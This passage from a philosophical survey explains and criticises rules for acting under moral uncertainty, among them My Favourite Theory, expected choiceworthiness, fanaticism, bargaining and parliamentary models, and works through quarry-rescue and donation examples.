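A theory gains one point from going up when the paper favours it and loses three when the paper doesn't. The paper would have to favour the true theory 75% of the time for the gains to match the losses. If the evidence were stronger, the example would need a bigger loss but would work the same way.

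The reader's choices depend on what the paper argues, which may seem contrived. In another version of the case, a random event unrelated to the paper determines which choice the reader faces. If credence again rises to 60%, following My Favourite Theory has an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, compared with 6 for always going down.

The reader could avoid the problem by choosing a plan at the start and keeping to it, whatever they learn from the paper. Gustafsson objects that this means ignoring new moral evidence, and that there is no good reason to let a choice made at one moment determine all later ones.

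The argument also applies to other rules that avoid intertheoretic comparison. With only two theories and two options, My Favourite Option, the Borda rule, and rules that rescale each theory according to the available options all recommend going up every time. Without comparisons, these rules can use only the fact that, at each choice, two theories disagree and one has slightly more credence, so it is hard to see how they could recommend anything but the option that theory favours. They could give a different answer by taking into account options from the branch that did not occur, but Gustafsson finds it implausible that options no longer available should affect what it is right to do now.

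The problem arises only because the leading theory might change. A reader who knew that T1 would stay ahead would go up after one result and down after the other, and no plan is better by T1's standard. Under My Favourite Theory, people therefore follow one theory only while it remains their favourite, and those who expect to keep learning about ethics cannot count on it remaining so.

Gustafsson ends with two possibilities. One is to choose an exchange rate, even an arbitrary one, and always use it to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which guarantees that no other plan is better on every theory. The other is that rationality requires certainty about morality, in which case a rational person would never face the question of how to act under moral uncertainty.

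### Does moral uncertainty matter at all?

Some philosophers think that what people ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, not on how confident they are in it. This view, called externalism, also involves acting on a single theory, but on the true one rather than the most credible one.

*Running Risks Morally* (Weatherson 2014) contrasts two people who take a risk. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and is fairly sure that an unmarked bottle contains syrup, though it might contain arsenic. Martha has concluded that eating meat is permissible, but has some doubts. Weatherson assumes that both are right, but argues that Carla still acts wrongly if she uses the bottle, because she risks poisoning people. Martha does nothing wrong by eating steak, because she knows exactly what she is doing and it is in fact permissible.

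One might object that Martha should choose tofu because tofu is definitely permissible and it is wrong to risk doing wrong when a safe option is available. Weatherson replies that this principle makes ordinary doubt incoherent. If Martha accepts it and knows she has doubts about eating steak, she can infer that eating steak is definitely wrong, so she can no longer be unsure. This reply does not work against weaker principles, such as that taking the risk is irrational rather than wrong. Against these, Weatherson argues that avoiding moral risk for its own sake requires an unattractive motive, a concern with being in the right rather than with animals, people or anything else that matters.

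*The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (Harman 2015) argues that if what people ought to do, given their state of mind, depended on their moral beliefs, then someone certain of a false moral view would be blameless for acting on it. Harman thinks that conclusion is clearly mistaken. In Harman's example, Max works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect the family's finances. He is to blame if he does so, because he knows he is killing innocent people.

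Harman's case of Bernard is particularly awkward for My Favourite Theory. Bernard is a slaveholder in the early 1800s who is 90% sure that he is morally required to beat the people he enslaves when they disobey. He has heard abolitionist speeches and has 10% credence that the beatings are deeply wrong. Under My Favourite Theory, he should continue. A rule that takes stakes into account could require him to stop because of his 10% doubt. According to Harman, he should stop because beating people is wrong, whatever he believes. But a rule that gives weight to small credences can also go wrong. Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, but a conservative speaker has left him with 10% credence that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If the supposed wrong is grave enough, such a rule would require him to break his promise, while My Favourite Theory gives the right answer, that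 he should keep it.

These cases show that good advice about uncertainty cannot make up for bad moral beliefs, but they don't show that such advice is useless. MacAskill and Ord ask what a rational and morally conscientious person with given beliefs would choose, and someone who chooses that way can still be to blame. They also point out that people may not know whether their uncertainty is factual or moral. Someone may be sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons, without knowing whether the doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which experiences matter. If externalism is true, she may need to find out which before deciding what to eat.

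The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Abelard Podgorski's argument that ignoring moral beliefs can even lead to choices that are certain to be worse when an agent's moral and factual beliefs depend on each other. Externalism also gives little practical guidance. The rescuer already knows what will happen to the animals in each shaft, and externalism adds only that the right choice is the one the true theory recommends.

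## Maximising expected choiceworthiness

A rescuer who cannot tell which theory is true can still take both into account. Under maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), the rescuer picks the option with the highest credence-weighted total. For an option a, the total is

EC(a) = Σ c(T) × CW(a, T), summed over every theory T,

where c(T) is the credence in theory T and CW(a, T) is the option's choiceworthiness on that theory. With 40% credence in Singer's view and 60% in Kagan's, the quarry works out like this:

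| Option | Calculation | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Block Shaft A | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 10 | 10 |
| Block Shaft B | 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 | 11 |
| Block neither | 0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 8 | 11.2 |
| Partly block both | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0 | 0 |

The rescuer should therefore block neither shaft. Blocking Shaft A, which My Favourite Theory requires, comes third.

If the credence in Singer's view is p, the first three totals are 10, 5 + 15p and 8 + 8p. Blocking neither beats blocking Shaft A when p is above 1/4, and beats blocking Shaft B when p is below 3/7. So there is a range of credences for which the best choice is an option that both theories rank second. The range is fairly narrow. It leaves out the even split of the original story, where blocking Shaft B wins by 12.5 to 12. (If one uses the story's own count of surviving animals, which gives 18 and 9 for blocking neither, the range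 runs from 1/9 to 2/3 and the even split falls inside it.)

MEC averages the scores of each option and picks the option with the highest average. It does not average the options themselves, which here would mean putting half the bricks in each shaft and killing every animal. The rescuer would take the same option every time the same choice came up. Drawing lots cannot improve on this, because no lottery can score higher than the best option in it. A coin toss between the two shafts, for example, has an expected score of 10.5, halfway between 10 and 11. MEC chooses a compromise only when one is already among the options and scores best. A small change in credence can also change the choice abruptly. When credence in Singer's view rises from 42% to 43%, the rescuer should switch from blocking neither shaft to blocking Shaft B.

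### Choosing what is known to be second best

Even without moral uncertainty, there are cases in which everyone would choose an option they were certain wasn't the right one. In the best-known case, a hundred miners are all in one of two shafts, and the rescuer thinks each shaft equally likely. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all of them, and blocking the other drowns all of them. If the rescuer does nothing, ten die whichever shaft they are in. Someone who knew where the miners were would block that shaft. The rescuer doesn't know, so blocking a shaft saves 50 miners on average, while doing nothing saves 90.

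Philosophers call this a Jackson case, after Frank Jackson. Kaczmarek and colleagues explain that in such a case the agent should choose an option she knows to be suboptimal, because anything else would be unacceptably reckless. The doctor with one vial of medicine for a human and a chimpanzee faces a moral version. Because her credence is evenly split, giving the whole vial to either patient has an expected score of 50, while dividing it scores 73.5. The quarry is a weaker example, since blocking neither shaft beats the next-best option by only 0.2 and nobody would call blocking Shaft B reckless.

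MacAskill and Ord conclude from the doctor's case that no rule can be correct if it always selects an option that some theory ranks first. They also reject Jacob Ross's suggestion that the central question is which moral theory to accept, because the doctor could not reach the sensible choice by accepting any one theory and following it.

Michael Zimmerman has defended the principle that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong, which would rule out dividing the vial. MacAskill and colleagues think this principle sounds right only because it resembles a better one, that a conscientious person never does what she believes is wrong instead of something she believes is right. The doctor believes that dividing the vial is wrong, but she doesn't believe either alternative is right, because each has an even chance of being a serious mistake.

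### The analogy with ordinary risk

Jackson cases show that stakes matter, but not that one should take an average. MacAskill and Ord argue for averaging by analogy with factual uncertainty, where the standard theory is to maximise expected utility. That theory applies in the same way whether the uncertainty is about biology or anything else, and they think it would be arbitrary to make an exception for moral claims.

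Expected value can apply even when the answer is not a matter of chance. Suppose someone offers you $10 if the 1,000th digit of π is a 7. Unless you have worked the digit out, the bet is worth $1 to you, although the digit is fixed. Moral uncertainty can be treated the same way, even though a fundamental moral theory, unlike the outcome of a coin toss, is necessarily true or necessarily false. MacAskill and Ord's claim is also conditional on how people should treat ordinary risk. If Lara Buchak is right that people may reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes there, they may do the same with moral risk.

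Maximising expected choiceworthiness averages an option's scores across moral views, weighted by credence, so the result depends on the stakes as well as on which view is most likely. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a lottery winner who could give the money to a malaria charity or to close relatives. On an impartial view with 40% credence, the charity scores 1,000 and the family 10. On a family-centred view with 60% credence, the charity scores 40 and the family 60. The expected scores are 424 for the charity and 40 for the family, so the charity wins even though the family-centred view has more credence. People reason in a similar way when they wear a seat belt on a journey that will almost certainly be safe.

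Kaczmarek and colleagues doubt the analogy but don't think their doubts refute MEC. Every outcome in a casino or a football match has a value in dollars or points, but moral theories may have no common unit. An absolutist sorts actions into permitted and forbidden, while some utilitarians recognise only better and worse outcomes, so it isn't obvious that they are measuring the same thing.

They also question whether a morally uncertain person should look for the best gamble. They find it more attractive to look for the best compromise between the theories, and point out that MacAskill himself has described the problem that way.

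Their remaining doubt concerns charity. A donor has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming children does five times as much good as a dollar spent on soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she gives d% of her money to deworming, its value is 100 + 4d on the first theory and 500 − 4d on the second. The expected value is

0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d,

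which is highest when d is 100. Under MEC she should give everything to deworming, and she should do the same with 51% credence. Kaczmarek and colleagues, like many philanthropists, would rather see her split the money.

The all-or-nothing result depends on each further dollar doing as much good as the last. If returns diminish, MEC can favour a split. Suppose each theory values only its own cause, and the value grows with the logarithm of the money spent. The donor then maximises 0.6 ln d + 0.4 ln(100 − d), which gives d = 60, matching her 60% credence. (The same calculation led a model trained with log loss to answer yes 60% of the time.) Kaczmarek and colleagues are right that a proportional split is a coincidence under MEC, since other rates of diminishing return would give other splits. But one donor's gift is small compared with the needs of a large charity, so in practice returns barely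 diminish and MEC will usually recommend giving the whole sum to one cause.

### Putting theories on one scale

Because MEC adds scores from different theories, its choice at the quarry depends on the assumption that a giraffe's life has the same value on both views. One could instead equate the value of a canary's life, or of a human life. If Kagan's view gives a giraffe half the status of a human, and both views value humans equally, every score in Kagan's column falls by half. The credences stay at 40% and 60%:

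| What has the same value on both views | Block Shaft A | Block Shaft B | Block neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A canary's life | 28 | 20 | 25.6 |
| A giraffe's life | 10 | 11 | 11.2 |
| A human life | 7 | 9.5 | 8.8 |

Each comparison leads to a different choice, and neither theory taken alone settles which row to use.

MacAskill and Ord reply that some comparisons are obvious. Ordinary utilitarianism and a variant that ignores only Richard Nixon's well-being agree about everyone else, so a unit of anyone else's well-being should have the same value on both. Giving to Oxfam also plainly matters more on Singer's view of poverty than on common-sense morality, and this is already a comparison between theories. By this reasoning, the last row of the table is probably the best, because the two views of animals agree most clearly about human lives. The comparison then counts in favour of blocking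 Shaft B.

For other pairs of theories, the cases where they agree don't fix a single exchange rate between their units. MacAskill and colleagues consider utilitarianism and prioritarianism. Suppose a drug would give two people nine more years each, and the prioritarian values a life by the square root of its length. Both theories hold that saving two people of the same age is twice as good as saving one. If both people are 16, saving each one adds 25 − 16 = 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, so equating the two values makes a prioritarian unit worth 9 utilitarian units. If both are 64, saving each one adds 9 and about 0.54, which makes a prioritarian unit worth about 17 utilitarian units.

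#### Giving each theory equal say

When theories really are incomparable, MacAskill and colleagues propose stretching or shrinking each theory's scores so that theories with equal credence have equal influence. Ted Lockhart had earlier suggested matching each theory's best and worst scores. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to match the variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean.

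Across the four options in the quarry, the variance is 56.75 on Singer's view and a quarter of that on Kagan's. Doubling scores quadruples their variance, so doubling Kagan's scores makes the two variances equal. His scores become 20, 10, 16 and 0, the same numbers as Singer's in a different order. With 40% credence in Singer's view and 60% in Kagan's, blocking Shaft A and blocking neither then tie at an expected score of 16, and blocking Shaft B scores 14. Blocking neither scores highest when the credence in Singer's view is strictly between 40% and 60%.

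Lockhart's method would also double Kagan's scores here, but the two methods give different results when a theory puts most options at one extreme or the other. Suppose someone has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying, and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose worst outcome is ten billion people living in agony. Lockhart's method matches the extremes of the two theories, which makes a lie as bad on the first theory as that outcome is on the second. The person should then refuse to lie to a murderer even to save their family. Matching the variance gives the absolutist theory less influence, because scores that cluster at the extremes have a large variance for their range.

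There is also a more principled argument for matching variance. A theory that gives every option the same score is completely indifferent, so it has no influence on the choice. If each theory's scores are treated as a point in a space with one dimension per option, matching the variance puts every theory at the same distance from its nearest point of complete indifference.

The method has some awkward consequences. If the rescuer could block Shaft B with either bricks or sandbags, counting these as two options would mean multiplying Kagan's scores by 2.23, and blocking Shaft A would win. MacAskill and colleagues fix this by giving each option a size, so that dividing an option also divides its weight. They have no similar fix for options that disappear. If blocking Shaft B became impossible, the multiplier would drop to 1.53 and blocking neither would win by 13.7 to 13.2, even though blocking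 Shaft B had ranked last of the three. They could avoid this by calculating the variance over all conceivable options, but nobody could do that calculation, so they tentatively accept the inconsistency.

*Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) makes a more serious objection, that equal say removes the sensitivity to stakes that made MEC attractive. Someone might be evenly split between Singer's demanding view of poverty and Dudeism, a joke religion inspired by the film *The Big Lebowski* that mainly teaches people to take it easy. After normalisation, going bowling would have as strong a claim on this person's time as saving lives.

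With only two options, two theories' scores have the same variance exactly when the gaps between the options are equal, so after normalisation every theory that isn't indifferent has the same amount at stake. The option with more credence behind it then wins, as under My Favourite Option, so the lottery winner should give the money to the family. MacAskill and colleagues would answer that normalisation is only for incomparable theories, and that it makes no sense to insist that one of them has more at stake than another. This is a fair defence of the method, but it means the strongest argument for MEC applies only where comparisons are already available.

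### Does the rule ask too much?

Singer argues that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. Most people reject the argument, but few can be certain that it fails, and everyone agrees that giving is at least permissible. It seems to follow that they should give, however small their credence in Singer's conclusion. Kaczmarek and colleagues find this upsetting, because a man who has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car, and is confident that morality lets him buy it, would have to give it up because of a slight doubt.

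MacAskill and Ord first reply that the objection counts the same consideration twice. If a moral theory seems too demanding, that is a reason to give it less credence, which already reduces its effect on the choice.

They also deny that giving is free of moral risk. A person may have some reason to spend the money on themselves or their family, so if Singer is wrong, giving it away could be a slight mistake. In the 2020 book, MacAskill and colleagues put the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,200. They think common sense would require someone to pay that much for even a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child. That would make keeping the money if Singer is right at least ten times as serious a mistake as giving it away if he is wrong, so giving is the better choice for anyone with at least 10% credence in his conclusion. They find the intuition much shakier for a one-in-a-hundred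 chance, so someone with less than 1% credence might reasonably keep the money.

These figures are rough, as they admit, and use one intuition about drowning children to measure a difference between whole theories. Still, the exercise shows that to apply MEC, the man with the savings has to estimate how likely Singer is to be right and how much would follow from that, rather than just notice the possibility.

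### Theories with enormous stakes

A rule that responds to stakes can hand control to a theory that the agent barely believes. Baker gives a case with two options, here called the modest option and the extreme option:

| Option | Moderate theory (credence 99.999%) | Extreme theory (credence 0.001%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest option | 10 | 5 | about 10 |
| Extreme option | 5 | 1,000,000 | about 15 |

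Under MEC the agent should choose the extreme option, despite being 99.999% sure that it is the worse one. MEC favours this option once the extreme theory's top score exceeds 500,000. A lower credence in that theory would only raise the threshold. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

MEC also has trouble with infinite stakes. MacAskill and Ord imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism and has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. If absolute wrongness means a score of minus infinity, MEC implies that he must not lie. But Doug should also have a little credence in a theory on which letting the ten die is absolutely wrong. Every option then has some chance of being infinitely good and some chance of being infinitely bad, so its expected score is undefined and MEC gives no guidance on any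 decision.

Their main reply is that ordinary decision theory has the same problem. A gambler who maximises expected value would also hand over their wallet to a stranger who promised a large enough reward. So whatever solves the problem for factual uncertainty should also solve it for moral uncertainty, and in the meantime the problem is no reason to treat the two differently.

MacAskill and Ord add that Doug may be comparing the theories wrongly. He has assumed that both give a life the same value and differ on how bad lying is. If he instead assumes that lying is equally bad on both, saving a life has infinitesimal value on the absolutist view and ordinary value on the utilitarian one. Saving ten lives outweighs this lie 99 times over on utilitarianism, so Doug should lie as long as his credence in this way of comparing the theories is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. They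 admit that the first comparison seems more natural. The reply also helps only with theories that have infinite stakes, and it doesn't change Baker's table.

#### Borrowing a solution from decision theory

Baker examines the solutions that decision theorists have offered for ordinary risk and doubts that MEC can use any of them.

An individual's preferences might have an upper limit, beyond which more of a good thing makes no difference, but some moral theories have no such limit. On some forms of utilitarianism, each additional happy person makes the world better by the same amount, however many there already are. Preferring theories with a limit doesn't help the agent, because any credence at all in a theory without one brings the problem back.

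The agent could instead keep the theories' scores unchanged and add caution by converting each score x into a utility that levels off. With the function 100 × tanh(x/100), a score of 10 becomes 9.97, 5 stays at about 5, and 1,000,000 becomes 100. The modest option now wins by 9.97 to 5. But the function also removes real differences between large scores. Suppose one option scores 100,000 on a theory with 49% credence and nothing on its rival, which has 51%, while another option scores 10,000 on the rival and nothing on the first theory. Both large scores become 100, so the second option wins by 51 to 49, even though the first option's original score was ten times as large.

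An agent might also be unsure whether this much caution is appropriate. If they average across the cautious rule and plain MEC, the extreme option can still win, because its score under plain MEC grows without limit. Baker thinks a defender of the cautious rule could refuse to average again, arguing that people should follow the correct decision theory whether or not they are sure of it. That would be a surprising position for someone who thinks people should hedge between moral theories.

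Another approach is to ignore possibilities we know to be false, such as the stranger's promise of an enormous reward. Baker accepts that we may know the stranger is lying, but does not accept that we know every high-stakes moral theory is false. Any moderate theory has a magnified version, on which the same actions are right for the same reasons but everything matters a million times more. Since the two theories agree about every case, we cannot tell them apart by our usual ways of testing moral theories.

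Defenders of MEC could accept fanaticism. They would then have to spend their time investigating theories with ever larger stakes, and Baker suspects this would lead them out of philosophy and into comparative religion and mysticism.

### Averages that ignore extreme scores

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* illustrates its alternatives to the credence-weighted average with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One person is certainly in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the left-hand room. The robot gives 99% credence to utilitarianism, under which entering the left room scores −1 and entering the right room scores −2. It gives 1% to a theory with a near-absolute duty to help a person in immediate danger, under which the scores are −10,000 and −1,000. The expected scores are about −101 for the left room and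 −12 for the right, so maximising the average sends the robot to the right room, even though it has 99% credence in a theory that favours the left.

A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest scores before averaging. If the robot discards scores holding up to 10% of the credence at each end, the 1% theory drops out and the robot goes left. The weighted median, the score with no more than half of the credence above it and no more than half below, has the same effect.

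The paper also formally defines a rule as fanatical at level k if, for any initial set of theories and options, adding some theories with a total credence of at most k can determine the ranking and overturn the original theories' choice. MEC is fanatical at every level, however small. A mean trimmed by 10% is fanatical only at levels above 10%, so the robot's second theory would again determine the choice if it had 11% credence. The median is not fanatical at any level below one half.

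The drawback of that protection is that when one theory has more than half of the credence, the median is always that theory's score. In the quarry, the rescuer would follow Kagan's view and block Shaft A, as under My Favourite Theory. Someone who was 51% sure that causing harm is no worse than allowing it would again have to risk a grave wrong to avoid a slight one. The mean trimmed by 10% does better in the quarry, where blocking neither shaft still wins because each theory has too much credence to discard. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* favours moderate trimming but offers no way to decide how much.

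### Why no rule avoids every problem

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, whose work Baker draws on, have shown that every way of ranking ordinary gambles has at least one of three unwelcome features. If the analogy with risk holds, their argument carries over to moral theories, and replacing these repairs with a cleverer formula would not avoid all three.

Suppose an agent has an option that is very good on a theory with 50% credence. A second prospect lowers the credence by a hundredth of itself, to 49.5%, and makes the stakes on that theory much larger. It seems reasonable to prefer the second, since the credence has hardly changed. After 1,000 such steps, the credence is about 1 in 46,000. If each prospect is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, then the last prospect is better than the first, and an agent who prefers the better prospect gives up an even chance of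 something very good for a minute chance of something enormous.

MEC implies every step of this argument, and therefore fanaticism. One way to avoid this conclusion is to hold that at some step no increase in the stakes would make up for a 1% reduction in a credence. The levelling-off utility function and trimming both have this effect. The other way is to deny that "better than" is transitive, and accept that each prospect is better than the last while the final one is worse than the first.

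So a counterintuitive case is not a decisive objection to MEC, because rival rules will have counterintuitive cases too, but it does matter which cases they are. Most decisions do not involve a theory with one-in-a-million credence and a million times the stakes. For those that do, a rule with an arbitrary cut-off may be more acceptable than one that any sufficiently extreme theory can dominate.

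### Scoring options by the agent's own desires

Makins thinks several of these problems arise because MEC depends on how much value a theory assigns to an option. Some theories, such as the Ten Commandments, assign no amounts. Those that do may use scales that can't be compared, and the amounts can be so large that they overwhelm everything else.

Makins would ask instead how much the agent would want the option, supposing that the theory were true. The agent then maximises

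ED(a) = Σ c(T) × d(a | T), summed over every theory T,

where d(a | T) is the strength of that desire. Someone deciding whether to tell a friend the truth about their terrible singing can consider how much honesty would matter to them if lying were absolutely forbidden, even though the prohibition comes without a number. All the scores describe one person's desires, so there is no need to convert between theories. And a theory with astronomical stakes has astronomical influence only if the agent would care about it to that degree.

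The philosopher Richard Bradley has questioned whether it makes sense to compare desires formed under different suppositions. Makins answers that we do this all the time, for instance when we judge that we would enjoy the beach if it were sunny but not if it rained. Another difficulty arises for those who think that believing an action to be right always gives a person an overriding motive to do it. On that view, the agent's desires would match the theory's stakes, however high, and fanaticism would return. Makins doubts that many people who hold this view would regard fanaticism as a problem.

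The change makes the right choice depend on how much the agent cares about morality. Two rescuers at the quarry with the same credences and facts could choose differently because one would care less about canaries even if Singer were right. Under MEC, the slaveholder's 10% doubt about the beatings could be reason enough to stop. Under Makins's proposal, he has that reason only if he would mind doing something deeply wrong. If he wouldn't, he may deserve moral condemnation, but he isn't making a mistake about how to pursue what he wants.

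## Dividing influence among theories by share, bargain or vote

Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a case, Torn Up, in which a donor named Jane has 60% credence that she should fund deworming and 40% that she should fund soup kitchens. Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) would usually require her to give everything to deworming, but they think she should split her money 60/40.

The general rule, called Proportionality, is that someone with x% credence in a theory should use x% of her resources as that theory recommends. Some large donors already do something similar. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, for example, has divided its credence among several "worldviews" and allocated money to each.

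The wish to split donations among moral theories might only be a bias. Lloyd (2022), in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, notes that people often spread their savings equally over whatever funds a provider offers, so people offered four bond funds and one stock fund put four-fifths of their money in bonds. Lloyd replies that the intuition about donations survives reflection much better than any intuition about savings, but this won't persuade a reader who never had the intuition about donations.

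### Where splitting fails

Proportionality offers no guidance when the options can't be divided. In Trolley, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless you push a man called George into its path, which will kill him. You have 10% credence in a theory that requires the push and 90% in one that forbids it, but you can't push George 10%. Even if you could dangle his legs over the track, so that he lived and only one stranger died, you would still fully violate his rights.

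Splitting can also be reckless. In the quarry case, dividing the bricks between the shafts scores 0 on both Singer's view and Kagan's.

In a third case, Procreation, the shares cancel out. Jane is now evenly torn between total utilitarianism, on which it is good to create happy people, and anti-natalism, on which it is gravely wrong to create anyone. She can fund a fertility charity, a contraception charity or bed nets against malaria. If f, c and m are the shares of her money that go to each, Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose that the two theories value her giving as follows:

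total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

Splitting the money equally between fertility and contraception scores 0 on both theories, the same as throwing it away. Giving it all to bed nets scores 3 on both. But if each half is spent according to one theory, neither half will go to bed nets, because a dollar for a theory's preferred cause scores higher on that theory than a dollar for bed nets, whatever happens to the other half.

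### Bargaining from a proportional share

Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore keep Proportionality as a starting point and add trade, building on an earlier sketch in Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022). They imagine that each theory has a representative who owns a share of Jane's money equal to her credence in the theory. The representatives can sign a contract about how to use their shares together. If they can't agree, each spends their share on their favourite cause. No representative will sign a contract that is worse than this fallback by their theory's standard.

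Several contracts may pass that test, and to choose among them the account borrows a formula from the mathematician John Nash. The representatives agree on the option a that maximises

[CW₁(a) − CW₁(d)] × [CW₂(a) − CW₂(d)],

where CW₁ and CW₂ are choiceworthiness on the two theories and d is the fallback. The product favours even gains: 4 for each side gives 16, while 2 and 6 give only 12.

Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the winner unchanged. So the account needs no exchange rate between theories, and a theory gets no extra influence from having very high stakes. Nash proved that his solution is the only one with this property and three others: no alternative is better for one party without being worse for another, parties in identical positions do equally well, and removing a losing option doesn't change the winner.

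In Torn Up, there is no contract that both representatives would sign, because moving a dollar from one cause to the other helps one representative and hurts the other. Jane therefore splits her money 60/40. In Procreation with even credences, the fallback is worth 0 to both representatives, and the best contract gives everything to bed nets.

If Jane instead has 60% credence in total utilitarianism, the fallback becomes 2 on that theory and −2 on anti-natalism. The product is then highest when she gives 88% to bed nets and 12% to the fertility charity, a split that scores about 3.8 on total utilitarianism and 1.4 on anti-natalism. Credence affects the bargain only by improving one theory's fallback.

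The account is also less demanding than MEC. Suppose the man who has saved for his dream car has 5% credence in Singer's view of poverty. Singer's representative then owns 5% of the savings and has nothing to trade for the rest. The representative of common-sense morality is indifferent, since that theory permits both buying the car and donating. The man may therefore donate all his savings or only the 5%.

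### Drawing lots instead of dividing

When a choice can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues replace shares of money with lottery tickets. Each representative's chance of making the decision equals the credence in their theory, and representatives can make contracts before the draw.

A 60/40 split of Jane's fortune gives both causes money for certain, while a 60/40 lottery gives one of them everything. If every dollar does as much good as the last, the two are equally good on average. If returns diminish, the split is better on both theories. At the quarry the lottery is better, because dividing the bricks kills every animal and drawing lots saves some.

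With 40% credence in Singer's view and 60% in Kagan's, the lottery blocks Shaft B four times in ten and Shaft A six times in ten. Its expected value is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14 on Singer's view and 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8 on Kagan's. Weighting these values by credence, on the common scale that MEC uses, gives 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 8 = 10.4, which is better than the 10 for always blocking Shaft A but worse than the 11.2 for blocking neither.

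The representatives can improve on the lottery. With the even credences of the original story, the lottery is worth 15 to Singer's side and 7.5 to Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is worth 16 and 8, so both sides agree to it. With credences of 40/60, blocking neither gains 2 over the lottery for Singer's side but nothing for Kagan's, so the product of their gains is zero. The Nash solution, which maximizes that product, is to block neither shaft with probability 5/6 and Shaft A with probability 1/6. This is worth 15 to Singer's side and about 8.3 to Kagan's.

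Some people will dislike leaving a moral decision to chance, especially in Trolley. The two sides there have nothing to trade, so the lottery stands, and George has a 10% chance of being killed by someone who is 90% sure that pushing him is wrong. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They offer a second version, in which the representatives bargain as if there will be a lottery, but the agent then takes the option most likely to win it. Under this version, the agent leaves George alone, and the rescuer blocks neither shaft.

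This second version favors compromise much more than MEC does. With the values in the quarry table, it recommends blocking neither shaft whenever credence in Singer's view is between 24% and 76%. Under MEC the range is 25% to 43%, and that range shifts if the exchange rate between the theories changes.

But with two theories and only two options, there is no compromise to bargain over, so the second version follows whichever theory has more credence, however much is at stake according to the other. The lottery would at least give the other theory some chance of determining the choice.

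### What happens if talks fail

Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt had already applied Nash's formula to moral uncertainty. In their version, as Lloyd describes it, credence works as leverage in the negotiation itself. With credences c₁ and c₂, the standard formula for unequal bargainers maximises

[CW₁(a) − CW₁(d)]^c₁ × [CW₂(a) − CW₂(d)]^c₂.

They do not specify the fallback. It could be a lottery weighted by credence, the worst available score on each theory, or whatever would happen if the agent did nothing. The choice makes little difference at the quarry. With the 40/60 credences, the second and third fallbacks both lead to blocking neither shaft, and the first leads to a lottery that blocks neither 80% of the time.

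With money it can matter a good deal. Lloyd considers a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. Suppose the value of giving h% to health is √(h/100) on the first theory, so that each further dollar counts for less, and 1 − h/100 on the second. The formula then gives these results:

| If talks fail | Share for global health |
|---|---|
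| Each theory's representative spends their own share | 60% |
| A lottery weighted by credence decides who gets everything | 50% |
| Each theory gets its worst score | 43% |

The health theory does badly under the lottery because it is risk-averse. On that theory, a guaranteed 36% of the money is as good as a 60% chance of all of it, so its representative will accept a poor deal to avoid the draw. It seems odd that a theory should lose money because of its attitude to risk. The marketplace version avoids this by starting from the 60/40 split, which no contract can improve on for both sides.

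It is harder to say why one fallback is the right one. The representatives are imaginary, so there is no fact about what they would do if talks broke down. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest picking whichever fallback gives the most satisfactory theory overall. Kaczmarek and colleagues appeal to property. People in a market start with what they own, and each theory owns its share. This answer is more principled, but it assumes Proportionality by dividing the money in those proportions from the start. It therefore gives someone who doubts that Jane should split her money in Torn Up no new reason to think she should.

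### A parliament of theories

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) develop an idea that Nick Bostrom proposed in 2006. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and suggest compromises before voting.

Under ordinary voting, a theory with 51% of the delegates could ignore everyone else. Newberry and Ord prefer "proportional chances voting", in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. Even a large majority then has a reason to make concessions to a small minority, to keep an option it strongly opposes out of the draw. The draw never takes place, as in the second marketplace version, which follows this proposal. The delegates bargain in the belief that it will, but the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon realize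 this, but because the delegates are imaginary, we can stipulate that they don't.

In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates does too, 10% that clams count as well, and 20% that eating pork is absolutely forbidden. The pie is her favourite meal and the curry her least favourite. My Favourite Theory selects the pie, and My Favourite Option selects the linguine, which she thinks has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think that the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

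They admit that the case is described in too little detail for a formal verdict, and the linguine is a strong candidate. It is the first choice of the vertebrate delegates, the second choice of the human-welfare delegates and acceptable to those who only forbid pork. The ten delegates who care about clams would have to win over enough of the other ninety, and whether they could depends on how little the others mind giving up the linguine. A model that leaves this to the reader's sense of how a negotiation would go is easy to use but easy to manipulate. Newberry and Ord point out that there is no agreed best design for a real parliament either, so the analogy can't determine the model's rules.

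### How to group decisions

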